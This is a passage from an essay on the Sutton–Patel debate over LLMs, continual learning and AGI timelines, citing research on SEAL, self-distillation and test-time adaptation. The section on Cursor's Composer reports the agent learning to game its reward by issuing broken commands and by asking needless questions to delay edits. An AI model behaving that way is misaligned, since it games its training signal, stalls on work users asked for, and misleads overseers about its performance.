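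*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct experiment on gravity. The researchers trained a model of the type used for LLMs on millions of simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next, and it became extremely accurate. They then trained it a little further to output the forces acting on the planets, which follow from Newton's law of gravity. It did this badly. The simple formula that best fitted its answers bore little resemblance to Newton's and was different for each sample of solar systems.

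The model in this experiment had no human text to imitate. It was trained on the movements of the planets and still didn't find the law behind them, so replacing human data with observations of the world is not enough. The experiment is better evidence for Sutton's complaint about gradient descent and generalisation than for his distrust of next-token prediction, and he could have cited it in the interview. It doesn't show whether an agent that could act, by nudging a planet and watching what happened, would do any better.

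### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, a system built on human data solved a problem that people had failed to solve for roughly ninety years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the solution, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches while its total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force sets the fluid moving from rest, which the official problem statement allows. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof an AI model had yet produced.

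About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the proof at once, exchanging 2.7 million messages. They finished it 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Human knowledge went into this work at every stage. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem. After about a hundred agents had solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups.

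There was also a dispute over OpenAI's possible use of other people's work. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models.

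The proof is still a discovery. Silver and colleagues had warned that human data might "impose a ceiling" on systems that learn by copying experts, but this system drew on human mathematics and proved something no mathematician had. The proof is the best example so far of what Patel had in mind. The system resembles AlphaGo Master more than AlphaGo Zero, because it started from human knowledge and used a vast amount of computation to go further.

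Sutton had already offered an answer before the proof existed, when he distinguished mathematics from the physical world in his interview with Patel. He added in the Sequoia interview that Lean takes a proof from one known state to the next, much as the rules of Go do for a position. The Navier–Stokes result illustrates his distinction rather well, because the agents established what the equations imply without observing a real fluid. As OpenAI points out, a real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the result marks a place where the equations stop describing fluids. Finding out what a fluid does near that point would require an experiment.

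But the reply narrows Sutton's objection to using an LLM as a prior. Mathematics has a standard of right and wrong, so the objection doesn't apply there, and the prior turned out to be extremely useful. Knowing the rules explains little of the success, because human mathematicians knew them too. The remaining objection is that the method may not carry over to fields where nobody can easily check the answer.

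The mathematician's work includes some of those places. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but replies that the systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both are right, but Ord's point is closer to Sutton's 2019 call for agents that can discover as people do.

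### Where Sutton stands in 2026

Sutton has always counted LLMs as a partial success for his view. Even in the 2025 interview, he listed their skill with language among the biggest surprises of his career and said that learning and search had "just won the day" over hand-built systems. He told Sequoia Capital that LLMs are both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They scaled very well with computation, but they become a negative example when the internet's data runs out, because they relied on human knowledge and then have no way to get more.

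Labs hope to get around that limit with synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton calls this "a big mistake" because the world contains many other minds, each as complicated as the agent's own, so any simulation of it will be tiny by comparison and wrong in ways that matter. When one of the hosts brought up self-driving cars that learn mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and keep correcting it against real roads. He wants agents to learn from simulators they build themselves, so they can fix the errors as they find them.

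The argument that synthetic data is a mistake because simulators get the world slightly wrong is strong for driving but weak for mathematical proofs, since a proof checker doesn't introduce such errors. AlphaGo Zero also learned entirely from games it played against itself. Whether synthetic data is a mistake depends on whether something reliable can check it.

Sutton now sounds much closer to Patel on prior knowledge than he did in Edmonton. He said AlphaZero's success had made him feel vindicated, but that it "could have gone either way", because prior knowledge can help. He thinks having knowledge and gaining more of it "should be friends", and that they came to be opposed only because people fond of what they already knew kept dismissing learning. Javed told the hosts he had no objection to any amount of pretraining, as long as the model kept learning afterwards.

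## Learning on the job and the date of AGI

Patel and Sutton agree that LLMs can't learn on the job and that this is an important limitation. They disagree about whether engineers can add this ability to an LLM. Patel thinks the answer also affects how soon AGI will arrive.

### One bit per episode

In his October essay, Patel said that an LLM trained by RL on outcomes learns "on the order of one bit per episode", even though an episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a test with probability *q*, finding out whether it passed gives an average of

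H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits. This is 1 bit at *q* = 0.5 but only about 0.08 at *q* = 0.01, because the result is nearly always the failure one would expect. Either attempt might take 20,000 tokens. In pretraining, a text of that length would carry 20,000 bits for a model that gave each correct token a probability of one half.

The formula leaves out how useful the information is. One bit about whether a proof is correct may be more useful than thousands of bits about how mathematicians phrase things. Still, the formula explains why RL on outcomes is much better suited to a laboratory that can run millions of attempts than to a new employee.

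Sutton answers that an agent learns from more than reward. If a coding agent runs a program and gets an error message, it can use the message to update both its value function and its transition model, even if it later passes the test. Patel accepts this as a description of animals. He thinks reward in them trains some other learning system to pick up as much as it can from the environment.

He suggested two ways to give LLMs something similar. Developers could let the model fine-tune itself by calling a tool, and use RL to reward it for teaching itself well. Or they could let information flow beyond the context window, the limited text a model can take in at once. In-context learning emerged without anyone designing it, so Patel thinks models might then learn as flexibly over longer periods as they do within the window.

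### A model that writes its own lessons

Researchers at MIT had tried something very close to the fine-tuning tool four months before Patel's essay. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of statements that follow from the passage. A program fine-tunes a small set of added weights on the passage and the list, then tests the updated model with questions about the passage without showing it again. RL then trains the model to write self-edits like those that led to the best answers.

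The researchers tested this on a model with seven billion weights, both with one passage at a time and with 200 passages together:

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes, after RL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

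Training on the passage alone barely helped, which fits what Patel had heard about the naive method. Rewriting the material helped a lot, and the small model learned to rewrite it slightly better than the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, an even smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. After RL, its self-edits led to a correct solution 72.5% of the time, up from 20%. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because this kind of training could solve them.

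When a model using SEAL learned passages one after another, as it would in a job, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. This is catastrophic forgetting, although the model did not collapse completely. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that checks each edit and rejects or shrinks those that would do too much damage.

Testing one SEAL self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so two rounds of training, with 50 passages and five self-edits for each, would take four to six hours if the tests ran one at a time. That is manageable, but SEAL also needs a set of questions for every passage, and few employers write questions about everything they tell a new colleague.

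### Learning without forgetting

Fine-tuning usually trains a model on text that someone else wrote, which can move it far from its existing behaviour. On-policy training, such as RL, uses responses the model has written itself and tends to cause less forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) cites evidence that this benefit comes mainly from the reward-guided updates and not from an explicit KL penalty.

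Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to train on-policy without a reward function. They show the model an expert's solution *c* to a task *x* and treat this better-informed version as a teacher. The student is the same model without the solution. The student writes an answer, and each token *y* in it receives the reward

log π(*y* | *x*, *c*) − log π(*y* | *x*),

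where both probabilities also depend on the tokens before *y*. The reward is positive if seeing the solution would have made that token more likely. A long answer therefore yields thousands of separate signals, where a pass-or-fail test would yield one.

On tasks that involved using software tools, the model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time when shown a solution, so it was a good teacher. The researchers then taught one model three skills in sequence: using tools, answering chemistry questions and reasoning about medical cases. It kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began.

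This is the best evidence here against Sutton's suggestion that gradient descent on LLMs inevitably destroys what they knew. But a person picks up far more than three skills in a year of work, and the method works only if the model can already do the task when someone shows it how. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) extends the idea to tasks without expert solutions by giving the teacher a successful attempt or feedback from the environment. Its method, SDPO, taught a model a programming task with less forgetting than GRPO, a standard RL algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem.

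### Should experience go into context or weights?

A larger experiment from November 2026 tests both of Patel's routes together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) gave a nine-billion-weight model 109 tasks in four environments. The model had to fix bugs in one software project, manage files through a set of apps, take measurements in a simulated laboratory and repair queries to a financial database. The tasks in each environment had a lot in common, so an agent that remembered, for example, how the database was organised could work faster next time.

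The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored them before it could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. Without learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Adding records of its past attempts to its context raised this to 49.4%. Updating its weights with GRPO as well raised it to 51.6%, while using SDPO instead had mixed effects.

Most of the improvement came from context, while updating the weights, the part Sutton cares about, added only about two points. The agents that could reread their past work looked things up less often, but they also tended to skip inspecting and checking the task in front of them. Adding GRPO restored some of that checking. Something similar happens to people who have done a job for a while, except that the agents needed further training to start checking again.

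The result supports Patel's hope for in-context learning more than his hope for self-administered fine-tuning. But each environment had at most 44 tasks, and an automatic grader scored every attempt, which doesn't happen with a video editor's cuts. Weight updates do better in some settings. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite *CLaaS* (2026), a system that updates an LLM from its experience in use, as a case where weight updates beat in-context learning at following adversarial instructions.

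### Can an imitation learner become a continual learner?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that learning in context will never be enough. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he argues that a model trained to imitate people cannot imitate the way they learn. Studying a subject for months changes a person's brain, but an LLM in use has to reproduce the effect of all that learning with its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing text.

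In the discussion below the article, Byrnes asks readers to imagine an LLM trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model would fail at hard questions that go beyond the books. It would have to understand matrices before it could understand eigenvectors, and it has only a fixed number of layers to do both each time it produces a token. A student, by contrast, would return to the same page after a few weeks and find that it made sense.

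One commenter replied that the model can write notes and read them back, which gives it as many steps as it needs, and that RL could train it to write explanations that its early layters can use immediately. Byrnes answered that notes are just more textbook material, so a model that can't understand the books won't understand notes about them either.

Nobody has run this experiment. The agents in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study learned where things were and how the software behaved, not new concepts, so their success is compatible with Byrnes's prediction. The recent proofs are harder to reconcile with it because they required long chains of new results, but he can reply that they used concepts mathematicians already had.

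Byrnes believes that RLVR can't turn an imitation learner into a continual learner. Some readers take his article to show this, but he didn't set out to prove it. He told commenters that a system that keeps collecting data and updating its weights was outside the article's scope, because the learning would come from the code that runs the updates. His argument applies to RLVR that stops before release, but it doesn't rule out methods like SEAL or products that keep training.

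### Cursor's updates

One such product is already in use. The software company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, by turning real users' reactions into rewards, and produces a new version of the model every five hours. Cursor explains that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that training on real users avoids the errors a simulated user would introduce. Sutton makes nearly the same argument against synthetic data.

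According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to cheat by issuing broken commands, which spared it a negative reward, and by asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. An agent that learns on the job can also learn bad habits, and Cursor's engineers had to notice and correct these two.

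Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor's updates are a real example of continual learning, but an inefficient one. Cursor combines data from at least thousands of users and makes one update for everybody. Javed wants to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" about what it should learn. The large batches also protect the model, because an update based on a single example can damage what it has already learned. Most jobs provide only one stream of experience, so an agent learning on the job couldn't rely on large batches for protection.

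### Oak Lab's alternative

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from one such stream. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm, and proposes two changes to how networks learn. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight *w* by −α*g*, where *g* is the gradient for that weight and the step size α is the same for every weight. Sutton would give each weight its own step size and have the network learn the step sizes too. Most would be tiny, so a new example would substantially change only the weights that need to change.

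His other change is continual backpropagation, which Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. A standard network starts with random weights, and Sutton says training gradually uses up the variety they provide. Continual backpropagation keeps adding units with random weights, and ordinary training then tests whether they are useful.

Small step sizes protect old knowledge, while new random units help with loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning new things. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that loss of plasticity is just as bad for a continual learner as forgetting. It also describes evidence that a network that seems to have forgotten a task often still holds much of what it needs, and can recover the task if researchers retrain its output layers. If so, forgetting may be less fundamental than it looks,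 which would help Patel's argument as much as Sutton's.

Javed doesn't think anyone could add these algorithms to an existing LLM, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. He would train a new foundation model from scratch. This contradicts Patel's guess that a fairly simple addition will be enough, but it is compatible with Patel's larger claim, since the new model could still start with human text. Oak Lab hasn't yet shown that its approach works at that scale, which Sutton hopes to reach in the next couple of years.

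### Patel's forecasts in 2025

Patel had made continual learning central to his forecasts before he interviewed Sutton. In a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he called LLMs' lack of it a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools for his podcast and rated their work five out of ten. Human editors improve because they notice small things and learn what he and his audience like. An LLM may pick up his style partway through a session, but it loses this when the session ends.

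Patel compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after their first mistake and giving written instructions to the next. He thought there was an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. His test was an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences and his channel as well as a human would. He chose 2028 for an AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish.

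The replies questioned different parts of this:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of the *AI 2027* scenario, put the even-odds date for learning on the job at the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research, so that an advance due in 2032 would come years earlier. Until then, companies would fine-tune on data from real jobs every week and eventually every day. Cursor's five-hour cycle already looks much like this.
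- The researcher Ryan Greenblatt shared Patel's rough dates but thought people also learn at work by a process like RL. On this view, AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, and both are improving. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little RL could handle Patel's podcast tasks.
- The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz denied that the bottleneck was so important. People would build around what LLMs can do, and even without continual learning the effects would be transformative. Patel could give a model a curated set of his past edits, and leave comments in code to explain decisions that a summary might lose. Employers spend years training people, Mowshowitz added, but almost nobody has invested that much in training an AI for one job.

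Mowshowitz's suggestion about past edits has held up well. Mirtaheri and colleagues did something similar by putting old attempts into the context, and their agent's success rate rose by 20 points. That result doesn't show that an LLM could learn an editor's taste over six months. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever later agreed with Patel about the problem, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more optimistic.

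Patel returned to his worry about learning on the job in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He noted that AI laboratories were paying for RL environments to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such skills for themselves. He also described an AI researcher who told a biologist that it would be easy to train a model to recognise macrophages, a type of cell, on her slides. Patel argued that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and has many other small tasks, and that nobody can build a training programme for each of them.

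Patel expected AGI in the next decade or two and human-level continual learning in five to ten years, with gradual progress before then. Kokotajlo argued that automated researchers would find the missing algorithm first, but Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century without success.

### What changed in 2026

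By November 2026 Patel had accepted most of that argument. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best experts in every field, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

Progress in mathematics had changed his mind by showing that models could make discoveries by being very persistent and connecting ideas from different fields. He thinks AI research rewards the same strengths. He also had evidence from inside the laboratories. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks there was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development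 in August, up from under 1% in February.

Patel has not changed his mind about what the models lack. In his replies to objections later that month, he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He now thinks this gap matters less, because machines can check success in AI research, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects the resulting systems to be able to learn as people do.

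It is unclear whether researchers can measure learning on the job as easily as text prediction, and this is the argument's weak point. A critic, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replied that there are good general measures, including how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. This would be a fair test of fast learning, but it may not predict how well an AI understands one employer after six months. Measuring that directly would take six months, so even a very capable automated researcher could not repeat the experiment thousands of times.

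Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion hosted by Patel, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation and put the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that better software alone, with the same computers and real-world data, can keep accelerating AI research for long. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" as research speeds up.

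Erdil still expects considerable progress in 2027, including AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
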